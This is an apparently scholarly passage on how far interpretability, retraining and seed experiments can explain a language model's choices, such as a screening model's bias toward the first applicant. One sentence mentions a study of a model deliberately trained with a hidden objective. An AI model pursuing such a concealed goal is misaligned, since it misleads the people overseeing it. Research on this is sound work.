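Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be harmless if we only want to predict or control the model. It becomes a problem when the explanations make the same predictions for the cases we have tested but different ones for new cases. In one account of the screening model's scores, the first applicant gets a bonus. In the other, the same amount is subtracted from the second applicant's score. Both accounts predict the same choices between two applicants. With a third applicant of equal merit, the bonus account predicts that the first will usually win,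 while the subtraction account predicts that the first and third will win equally often. The company could rule out at least one account by adding a third CV.

### Claims that survive further interventions

How far such elimination can go depends on the claim. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let D be the information that an average trial provides for telling the actual mechanism apart from the most similar one that would make the claim false. Let α be the accepted risk of asserting a false claim. The expected number of trials is then at least

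log(1/α) / D

With a risk α of 5 percent, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D of 0.01 requires at least 300 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues describe two networks with the same input-output relation at a chosen delay but different internal connections. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

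They then tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and established 220 of 223 claims about circuits. Most tests concerned attention heads, the components of an attention layer that each move information between positions. A typical claim is that some set of at most two heads carries the answer. To test it, the researchers copy the activations of a set of heads from one prompt into another and count how often the model then gives the first prompt's answer.

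This is a good reply to the worry that interpretability can establish nothing, but it does not contradict Méloux and colleagues. The claim that some set of two heads carries the answer can be true of several sets at once, and it doesn't specify what the heads compute. In some models, though, only one set is sufficient. He and colleagues examined five copies of the language model GPT-2 small that differed only in their seed. In each copy, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was sufficient to work out who receives something in a sentence. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads. A stricter threshold for success also changed the number needed in some copies, so the size of a circuit depends partly on the test.

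Researchers might therefore be able to show, for example, that three heads in the screening model carry the information about which applicant comes first. It would be much harder to establish fully how the model weighs that information against the applicants' qualifications.

### Following features through training

The work described so far examines finished models. To find out when a mechanism formed, researchers need checkpoints saved during training and a way to recognise the same feature in each one. If they analysed each checkpoint separately, they would get a new list of features each time, and feature 512 in one list might not match anything in the next.

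Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solve this with a crosscoder that analyses 32 checkpoints of a model together. They run the same text through every checkpoint and give the crosscoder the activations. For each token, the crosscoder computes a single list of active features and reconstructs every checkpoint's activations from it, using separate weights for each checkpoint. Its training also penalises unnecessary activity, so a feature's weights shrink almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature does not exist. The size of the weights therefore shows how strong a feature is at each point in training.

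Ge and colleagues applied this to two models from the Pythia family, which are small by current standards and were built for studying training. Some features, mostly ones that respond to a specific token, already existed in the random starting network. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Until then the models had mainly learned how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. Features that respond to the previous token appeared first, between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only moderate (0.31) and the complexity ratings came from another language model.

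They also connected features to what the model could do. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not the nearer "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the smaller model's performance. The features that contributed most changed during training, so the mechanism behind this ability changed too.

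A crosscoder could help the company that trained the screening model, provided it had kept its checkpoints. If a feature for "the applicant listed first" was already strong before the model saw the 2,000 unbalanced examples, those examples did not create it, though they might have connected it to the choice of an applicant. The start of a list matters for many purposes, so a model could have such a feature long before it affects that choice. Ge and colleagues also examined only one layer of each model, so their method would miss changes in other layers. Even a complete record of when each feature appeared would not identify which part of the data produced it.

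### Tracing a circuit to the data that formed it

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) look for the training examples behind a particular component of a model. They use influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would differ if a given example had counted for more or less in training. Researchers usually use these to study an example's effect on an output, but Chen and colleagues estimate its effect on a component whose job they already understand, then check the estimates by changing the training data.

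Researchers have studied components such as induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" occurs again, an induction head uses what followed it last time to make "Sally" more probable. In experiments on Pythia models, removing or adding a small fraction of the most influential training examples significantly changed how induction heads emerged. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples had no effect, which suggests that the change didn't come simply from training on more or less data.

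Many of the influential examples were repetitive, structured text, such as LaTeX, which formats scientific papers, or XML, which labels data. This makes sense because a model can predict such text well by copying what came before. Adding data of this kind made the circuits form faster in models of several sizes.

Chen and colleagues found that the same changes to the data affected in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They take this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support that ability. The result is good evidence that the data affect both the heads and in-context learning, but repetitive text might also improve in-context learning without acting through the heads. Ruling this out would require changing the data while preventing the heads from changing.

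The work shows that researchers can connect a mechanism to its origin in training, at least in small models and for a well-understood component. Induction heads are an easy case because so much text contains repetition and copying it is very useful. A model's accidental preference for the first of two CVs may have less obvious sources.

### What a known mechanism leaves open

Suppose the company's engineers find three attention heads that carry information about which applicant comes first, and a feature that uses it to raise that applicant's score. When they switch the feature off, the model names the first applicant in 50 of 100 trials instead of 90, and it still recognises the stronger applicant when there is one. As far as these tests can establish, the engineers would then know how the model computes its choice. They could monitor the feature or keep it switched off. They could also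 answer someone who thinks that nothing in the model accounts for its choice.

They would still not know why training produced that feature. The same heads and feature could have come from the unbalanced examples, from the many lists in the pretraining text that put the best item first, or from raters who preferred answers that discussed the applicants in order. Even researchers who know how a model was trained have to guess about this. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that its trainers had deliberately given a hidden objective, and found that features related to the objective were active in every conversation. They wrote that fine-tuning had "most likely" created this link, which is plausible, but the graph could not confirm it.

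Knowing the mechanism can still narrow the search. If the feature is active only when the prompt concerns job applicants, the hiring examples are the obvious place to look first. If it is equally active for lists of paint colours, restaurants and television shows, the engineers should start with broader parts of the training data. To find out whether a particular part of the training caused the feature, they would have to change that part and see whether the feature still forms.

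## Retraining with different data, optimiser or architecture

Retraining is the most direct test of where a behaviour comes from, because it makes the change to training that is claimed to matter. For the screening model, this would mean training it again with the order of the 2,000 examples balanced. Prompt edits, checkpoints and interventions on activations can narrow down the possible causes, but none of them changes the training itself.

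The test is less reliable the more the two runs differ in ways other than the change being tested. Removing data without replacing it also shortens the run. A different optimiser changes how fast the model learns, so researchers have to choose whether to compare models after the same number of steps or at the same level of performance. They also need to train each version with several seeds to separate the effect of the change from that of the seed.

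### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether language models get their cognitive biases from pretraining, from the instruction data (the example answers used in post-training) or from chance events during instruction training. Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational choice, like those that psychologists find in people. The researchers measured 32 of them. In the test for anchoring, the model chooses what share of a resource to allocate to some purpose, and in one version the question first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares the answers with and without this anchor and is positive when the model is biased in the same direction as people.

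Itzhak and colleagues used two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 had a version tuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model separately on each dataset, with three seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. Models that share a dataset should resemble each other if biases come from the instruction data, while models that share a base should do so if biases come from pretraining.

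One measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, gave these average scores:

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Swapping the instruction data changes the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while swapping the base model changes it by about 0.3. This is a favourable example, because the researchers picked this bias after seeing that the original tuned models had opposite scores. To compare all 32 biases together, they treated each model's scores as a point and measured how tightly the points clustered under different groupings. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. So the base model matters more than the instruction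 data, but even the groups that share a base model overlap a great deal.

Individual biases can depart from the overall result. OLMo's average score for the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, was −0.55 after tuning on Tulu-2 and −0.15 after tuning on Flan, which suggests that the instruction data mattered for this bias. The random seed can matter too. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, so a researcher who trained only one could have reported a leaning in either direction.

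Itzhak and colleagues saved computing power with LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This might have limited how much the instruction data could change the models. However, they found the same ranking in six models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B by adjusting all the weights, with 0.096 for the base model and 0.014 for the instruction data.

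A more serious problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. The exchange shows that the overall pattern of biases depends mostly on something in place before instruction training, but not that the pretraining text was responsible. To test the text's role, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on two different bodies of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too costly.

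### An optimiser that leaves a mark

The clearest case for the optimiser concerns a pattern in a network's activations, not a decision. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In theory no position in this list is special, because one could rotate the list, making each new number a mixture of all the old ones, and adjust the weights to produce the same outputs. A large value should therefore usually be spread over many positions. But the researcher Tim Dettmers found that in large models a few positions hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other.

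Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what makes those places special. In a 200-million-parameter model, they measured kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and higher when a few extreme values dominate. They first suspected the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers and treat each place in the list slightly differently. But when they replaced these layers with a version that treats all places alike, the extreme values remained.

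The second possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. These models performed as well as the original, though one would expect them to do worse if they needed separate coordinates. The kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3. That left the optimiser, Adam, as the most likely remaining cause. But the researchers never trained the model with a different optimiser, and they accepted that a mechanism they hadn't thought of might be responsible.

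Adam is a plausible culprit because of how it adjusts each weight. In plain gradient descent, each step is the learning rate ε times the weight's current gradient. Adam uses a rescaled average of recent gradients instead:

change in w_i = −ε × m_i / (√v_i + c)

Here m_i is a running average of the gradient for weight i, v_i is a running average of its square, and c is a small constant. Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its path depends on the coordinates used for the parameters. Rotating the parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards changes the model that Adam produces, but not the one that gradient descent produces.

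Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error, so the runs differed in length as well as in optimiser. The difference in length is unlikely to explain the result, because the SGD run had far more time to develop extreme values and did not.

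The same kind of swap did much less in a larger model. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters and replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole. Excess kurtosis fell only from 1,819 to 1,575. It fell to 0.04 when they also made two changes to the architecture. One gave each normalisation layer a single scale for all places in the list. The other added a mixing step next to the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers and which they still trained with Adam. Either change reduced the kurtosis substantially when combined with Muon, but neither alone brought it that low. They reported no run with Adam and both architectural changes, so we can't tell whether the new optimiser was necessary.

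These extreme values can affect what a model outputs. After 100 billion tokens of training, the Adam model and the model with all three changes did equally well on ten benchmarks, averaging 41.5 and 41.4. When Park and colleagues compressed both models to four bits per number, which saves memory, the averages fell to 26.8 and 37.5, a difference that ordinary testing would have missed.

### Attention without the softmax

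An attention head scores each earlier token and turns the scores into weights with the softmax, the formula that also turns a model's token scores into probabilities. The weights always add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. In that case, much of the weight in practice goes to the first token, whether or not that token means anything. Researchers call this an attention sink.

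*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads had a sink, and 91 percent still did when the input was a random string of tokens. The share of heads with sinks hardly changed between the base model and its chat version, so the sinks come from pretraining.

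To test whether the softmax was responsible, Gu and colleagues trained models that computed each weight separately from that token's score, s_j:

weight on token j = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_j))

When attention weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, a head can give every token a weight close to zero. Models of up to a billion parameters trained this way developed no attention sinks. This is good evidence about the architecture, because the researchers identified a particular constraint and the sinks disappeared when they removed it.

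However, the softmax doesn't determine how many sinks a model has or where they are. In models of about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues varied weight decay, an optimiser setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. At the usual setting of 0.1, 18 percent of heads had a sink. At 0.5, 41 percent did, and at 5 almost none did, although that model was also much worse at predicting text. Sinks also disappeared when there was too little training data. When the researchers used the first five tokens as a prefix and changed the attention pattern and training objective to match, sinks appeared among the prefix tokens rather than only on the first.

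Park and colleagues later found that sinks persisted in their model without the extreme activations that often accompany them. Some researchers had thought that sinks caused these activations. Only the differences between scores matter in a softmax, so a head can favour the first token without pushing the scores of all the others to extremes. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax transformers need sinks, based on tasks where the right output depends on a trigger. If that is correct for such tasks, it would help explain why sinks are so common.

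Attention sinks may not be the source of the screening model's preference for the first applicant. A sink usually forms on the first token of the whole prompt, which probably belongs to the company's instructions and not to a CV. Gu and colleagues also found that attention to that token contributes little to the information the head passes on. A link between sinks and the choice of applicant would need its own test, such as training screening models with both attention formulas and comparing how often they pick the first applicant.

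### Why there may be no answer to "how much?"

After changing the data and the optimiser, a developer may want to know how much of a behaviour is due to each. Suppose, in an invented example, that researchers train models with and without a dataset D, using two optimisers, and count how often a behaviour occurs:

| | First optimiser | Second optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Without D | 5% | 5% |
| With D | 10% | 60% |

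Adding D raises the rate by 5 percentage points under the first optimiser and by 55 under the second. Changing the optimiser has no effect without D and adds 50 points with it. Both sets of figures are correct, and better measurement wouldn't help us choose between them.

We can still divide the total using a well-known method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation. We start with the first optimiser and no D, then add D and change the optimiser in each possible order, and average what each change adds. If D comes first, it adds 5 points and the new optimiser then adds 50. If the optimiser comes first, it adds nothing and D then adds 55. The averages are 30 points for D and 25 for the optimiser, which sum to the full rise from 5 to 60 percent.

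Crediting D with 30 points is a reasonable convention, but D did not raise the rate by 30 points in any of the four cells. We could equally say that D adds 5 points alone, the optimiser adds none alone, and the combination adds the other 50. The split also depends on the scale. The data's share is 55 percent when measured in percentage points, but 61 percent in log odds, which statisticians often use for rates.

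The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar point about genes and environments in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). Analysis of variance is a statistical method that divides the variation in a population into shares associated with different factors. Lewontin argued that these shares describe a particular population in a particular range of environments and do not measure how much each factor causes. If two people lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each person built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. He thought we should instead try to learn what each genotype would produce in each environment. The table of four cells gives that kind of information for D and the two optimisers.

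This problem affects only the question of how much each factor contributed. A contrastive question still has a definite answer. If the developer always uses the second optimiser and asks why the rate is 60 percent rather than 5, the answer is D. If every model includes D and the developer asks why this one has a rate of 60 percent rather than 10, the answer is the optimiser. A behaviour can therefore have a complete explanation, with nothing left to accept as primitive, even when there is no unique way to divide the credit for it.

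### Interactions in real training runs

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, provide a real table of this kind. They trained models of 125 million parameters with two optimisers. One was AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The other was SOAP, which first rotates the parameters and then applies AdamW's rule. They combined each with a standard architecture and with one that does without the usual normalisation layers. Their measure of kurtosis equals 1 when all units are equally active, so it isn't comparable with the figures above:

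| | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard architecture | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Without the usual normalisation layers | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing both the optimiser and the architecture lowers kurtosis by 60.2. Changing only the optimiser achieves 94 percent of that reduction, and changing only the architecture achieves 82 percent. These shares add up to 176 percent because either change removes most of what the other would have. He et al. suggest that the extreme values come from an interaction between normalisation layers and optimisers like Adam.

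The apparent strength of this interaction again depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. SOAP lowers kurtosis by 56.3 in one architecture and by only 10.8 in the other, but it divides kurtosis by similar factors, 12 and 10. In a third architecture, with a modified form of attention, SOAP lowers kurtosis only from 28.8 to 16.7, so the interaction appears by either measure. He and colleagues don't report how much these kurtosis figures vary between seeds, so small differences between them mean little.

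An interaction can even reverse an effect. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models pretrained with Muon and AdamW by how well they learned a new task and how much they forgot while learning it. For models of 60 million parameters later trained on mathematical questions, Muon gave the better result after 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining, but AdamW did after more, even though Muon had the lower pretraining error throughout. Which optimiser produces models that adapt better therefore depends on the amount of pretraining data.

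Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in how robust a model's predictions are. They measure robustness by how far the correct token's score lies above the average wrong score, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. A prediction with a higher ratio should be less likely to change when later training shifts the scores. In their language models, Muon gave the higher ratio with little data and AdamW with a lot. They also proved a related result for a simpler system that stores facts in a single matrix. After one update, plain gradient descent has a higher ratio than Muon if the number of facts is large enough relative to the size of the matrix, and its advantage approaches about 18 percent. The proof covers only the first update to an untrained matrix, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for full training runs.

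### What retraining costs

When training ingredients interact, researchers have to test them in combination, which takes many more runs. Four ingredients with two options each give 16 combinations, and training each combination with three seeds takes 48 runs. Li and colleagues used nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, mainly to compare two optimisers, and their largest models had 600 million parameters.

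Almost no one can repeat the pretraining of a leading model even once for such a test. Gu and colleagues called replicating Llama's pretraining intractable and designed small models instead. Another group, He and colleagues, did train a model of 7 billion parameters but was limited to 6 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. The evidence from retraining therefore comes mostly from small models, short runs or the late stages of training.

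Small models can be a good guide to larger ones if a result holds across several sizes. Attention sinks appear in a model of 14 million parameters as well as in models with billions. Other results change with size. On the mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens of pretraining per parameter in models of 30 million parameters, but at 10 in models of 600 million. An experiment at 100 tokens per parameter would therefore have favoured Muon in the smallest models and AdamW in the largest.

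Repeating only a late stage of training takes much less compute than repeating all of it, but it leaves in place whatever the earlier stages produced. Making a change only at that stage may also have a weaker effect than making it from the start. When *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon in fine-tuning, Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were about equal.

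The company with the screening model could probably afford to repeat its own post-training on two different base models, using the 2,000 examples in both balanced and unbalanced order. If balancing the order removes the leaning in only one base model, the effect of order depends on the base model, and the company should report the two results separately. If the leaning survives in both, the company can vary the rest of the post-training, but it would have to study the pretraining in smaller models or ask the base model's developer about it.

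## Repeating the same training with a different random seed

Suppose the company trains its screening model again with the same data, code and settings, and changes only the seed. If the new model favours the second-named applicant, the data and settings did not determine which applicant the model would favour. Repeated training therefore gives more direct evidence than any other design on whether a choice is primitive. It also measures how much two models differ when only the seed has changed.

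### Fifty runs from one recipe

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new language models and added them to five existing ones from the Pythia family. This gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same text and settings for 143,000 steps and differed only in the seed.

Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Only two runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. In both, the training error jumped and the test scores dropped. Signs of these failures appeared earlier in training, since statistics of the two runs' parameters had departed from those of the other eight runs long before the scores did. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 steps of a run to predict its final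 score reliably.

Individual answers varied more than total scores. To compare them, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a test has four options and models pick each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. Models trained with the same recipe thus differed much less in how many questions they got right than in which answers they gave. These are weak models, though, and a very small difference can change the answer of a model that is nearly guessing. The early peak may also be less meaningful than it seems, since van der Wal and colleagues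 suspect that all the models began with the same wrong default answer.

### Growing apart while improving

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities behind the answers, using five of the ten seeds. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions for the next token:

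KL = Σ_s p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The divergence is 0 when the models give every token the same probability. If one model gives "First" 90 percent and "Second" 10 percent, and the other gives them 60 and 40, the divergence is about 0.23. If the other model instead gives them 10 and 90, it is about 1.76.

Up to about step 16, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability, so they differed little. Between steps 16 and 256 they quickly became more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. From step 256 to about 2,000 they diverged sharply as they began to use the context. After that they slowly became more alike again. The error fell throughout, so the models were improving even while they diverged.

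In the final phase, larger models converged faster across seeds, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of common words and of function words such as "the" became similar across seeds, but predictions of rare tokens ended further apart than they began. The seed might therefore matter most for habits such as using a rare word like "goblin" unusually often.

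The trend comes only from pretraining, in models of at most 410 million parameters, so it does not establish that the seed hardly matters in models a thousand times larger.

### A score that moves and a language that does not

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a large seed effect when they fine-tuned a Qwen model of about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. These are the results on 1,000 Greek questions:

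| Seed | Average score | Score on logic | Requested answer line missing | Share of Greek in the reasoning | Words of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 1.00 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 1.00 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 1.00 | 152 |

Repeating the same training with a different random seed moved the average by 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or the recipe had. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had to drop five conclusions they had already written down. Only one effect of the recipe held up, a 6.9-point difference they had estimated from 15 separately trained models.

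Three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95 percent interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Two scores are nearly equal and the third is far lower, so the seed may cause an occasional failure rather than consistent variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate from the 4.4 estimate that they would need about 11 runs of each version to detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2.

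Some of the variation came from the model favouring one answer. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one configuration, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled "true" from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it answered "unknown" instead. This resembles a screening model switching its preference from one position to the other.

The language of the reasoning did not vary with the seed. Before fine-tuning, none of the model's 1,000 reasoning texts was at least 90 percent Greek, and afterwards the reasoning was in Greek with every seed. This measure cannot go above 1, so small differences might not show. The length of the reasoning has no such limit, but it varied only from 132 to 152 words, compared with a median of 1,010 before fine-tuning. So the fine-tuning explains why this model reasons briefly and in Greek with any seed,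 but it does not determine how often the model will answer "unknown".

### Two strategies from one recipe

Different seeds can also produce a few distinct kinds of model, such as the text classifiers that Saphra's co-authors found in separate clusters. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared copies of BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their training differed only in the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.

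The copies scored similarly on ordinary test sentences, with slight differences between the clusters. The clusters differed more on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. Models in the smaller cluster tended to accept that "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the judge", because both sentences contain the same words. Models in the larger cluster took grammar into account, but they also used grammatical shortcuts.

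Juneja and colleagues found the clusters by blending the parameters of two models, A and B:

blend = α × (parameters of A) + (1 − α) × (parameters of B)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from B to A. The error stayed low along the whole line when both models were in the same cluster, but rose in the middle when they were in different clusters. An optimiser that reduces the error in small steps will seldom cross a region of higher error, which fits the finding that models deep inside a cluster stayed there.

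If screening models behaved like this, a training recipe that led to a leaning towards the first position in 60 percent of runs would be producing two types of model in a fixed proportion, and no individual model would have to be undecided.

### Equally accurate models and single decisions

Multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models disagree on individual cases. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) count two models as equally good if their accuracies differ by no more than a small amount ε. The models show multiplicity if they also differ by more than a second threshold on something that matters, such as their predictions for particular people. The paper classes the seed as an arbitrary choice because developers usually learn its effect on the model only after training.

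How often models trained with different seeds disagree depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two of the resulting models gave the same answer in about 98 percent of cases when classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but in only about 68 percent on COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. Average accuracy on COPA was 73 percent. Two models with that accuracy would agree 61 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, so the shared training setup raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points.

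In medicine, such a disagreement can change a diagnosis. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays and images of blood cells. Each combination of dataset and architecture had 50 models, which differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The 50 models did not all agree on 1.2 percent of images for one architecture on blood cells, the lowest share, and on 50 percent for another on breast ultrasound, the highest.

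That count includes images on which 49 models agree and one does not, so a 50 percent share does not mean that half the diagnoses were random. In one ultrasound group, the "equally valid" models differed in accuracy by up to 16 percent, but the test set was too small to show that any of them was really better. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from models that were worse but could not be identified as such. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network on the ultrasound images, average accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.1 percent and the share of images with full agreement rose by 12.8 points. Where a larger network did not improve accuracy, overall agreement hardly changed.

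*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied predictions of whether people released from prisons in Catalonia would return. The researchers required their 78 models, all simple scoring rules, to have similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. They found the models by searching over ten seeds and several settings, so differences between the models do not isolate the effect of the seed.

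Two models drawn at random agreed on 91 percent of people, but all 78 models agreed on only about 70 percent. On the remaining 30 percent, two random models therefore agreed about 70 percent of the time. Most of the people the models disagreed on had scores near the threshold between the two predictions.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. On the test data, this policy wrongly labelled 28 percent of those who did not return as likely to return, compared with 43 percent for their ordinary scoring models. But it missed 31 percent of those who did return, compared with 17 percent for the ordinary models.

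### When an arbitrary decision wrongs somebody

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, though an applicant who loses a job because of a random seed may feel wronged. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they apply it to decisions that serve the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender who uses a poor test, for example, loses money by it. A rejected applicant could complain about the poor test only if the lender owed it to her to pursue its own profit efficiently, and it seems to have no such duty. If the lender rejects her because of her race, it does wrong her, but not because the decision is arbitrary.

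Creel and Hellman think the case is different when one algorithm makes decisions across a whole sector. They report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening product. A person misjudged by such a product may lose most of her opportunities at once. A harm that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. They recommend making the decisions less uniform, for example by adding randomness.

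By Creel and Hellman's definition, a model that a seed has picked from a set of equally accurate ones is not arbitrary, because no alternative would have served the employer better. Lockfisch and colleagues use "arbitrary" to mean that an equally good model could have decided otherwise. Creel and Hellman's argument can still apply to the choice of one model for everybody, since accuracy justifies using some model from the set but not having every employer use the same one.

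One objection is that some decision-makers owe people good decisions. A doctor has a duty to the patient, so a diagnosis that depends on the random seed seems troubling even if it happens only once. Creel and Hellman can accept this, because they make an exception where other rights apply. Singh and Castillo defend their policy on similar grounds. Spanish law requires a judgement of probability before release, and they argue that any remaining doubt should count in the prisoner's favour.

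Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, argue that developers need not choose blindly among good models. Suppose one model gives a group of applicants a 30 percent chance of success, another gives them 70 percent, and 65 percent actually succeed. The first model is wrong about this group, and a developer with a record of the outcomes can correct it. Haghighat and colleagues repeated such corrections for the pairs of models that disagreed most, which greatly reduced disagreement and kept accuracy competitive. Their corrections also pull predictions towards the average of all the models, which directly creates part of the agreement. The method also needs known outcomes, and a recruiter with two equally good CVs has no record showing which applicant to prefer.

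Giving every employer a model trained with a different seed would help less than Creel and Hellman might hope. A new seed can change the decision only for people about whom the models disagree. In the prison data, all 78 models agreed on about 70 percent of people, so if one model misjudged any of those people, all the others did too.

### What the seed explains

Suppose the company trains its screening model 20 times, changing only the seed, and 12 of the models favour the first-named applicant while eight favour the second. The data and the recipe then explain the rate of about 60 percent. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of that rate, with a 95 percent interval from 36 to 81 percent. Even a recipe that favoured neither applicant would produce 12 or more models favouring the first about a quarter of the time. With enough runs, the company could find out whether a change in the data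 changes the rate, and so measure the data's influence on the whole distribution of runs.

The rate does not explain why the model the company uses favours the first name. Suppose this model came from seed 7, and seed 8 gave the opposite leaning. Everything else was the same, so the difference in seed explains the difference in leaning. This is a contrastive explanation, so the choice is not brute. The choice is also unlike a chance event whose history leaves the outcome open, because the two runs had different histories from the first step.

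However, the explanation is thin. Eleven of the other 19 seeds also gave a leaning towards the first name, so a different seed would probably have given the same leaning. The number 7 also has no effect of its own. It is shorthand for the millions or billions of starting parameters and the data order that a program generates from it. If the company adds an example or a layer, the same number can generate different parameters or a different order.

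Even if one model's leaning is traced to seed 7, another company can't use that to predict the result of its own run with seed 7. Zhou and colleagues looked for a seed that did better across their 13 tasks, partly because many practitioners believe 42 is a good seed, and found none. The seed is a real cause, but knowing it doesn't help predict the next case. A choice that depends on the seed is therefore primitive only in the weak sense that its explanation does not generalise.

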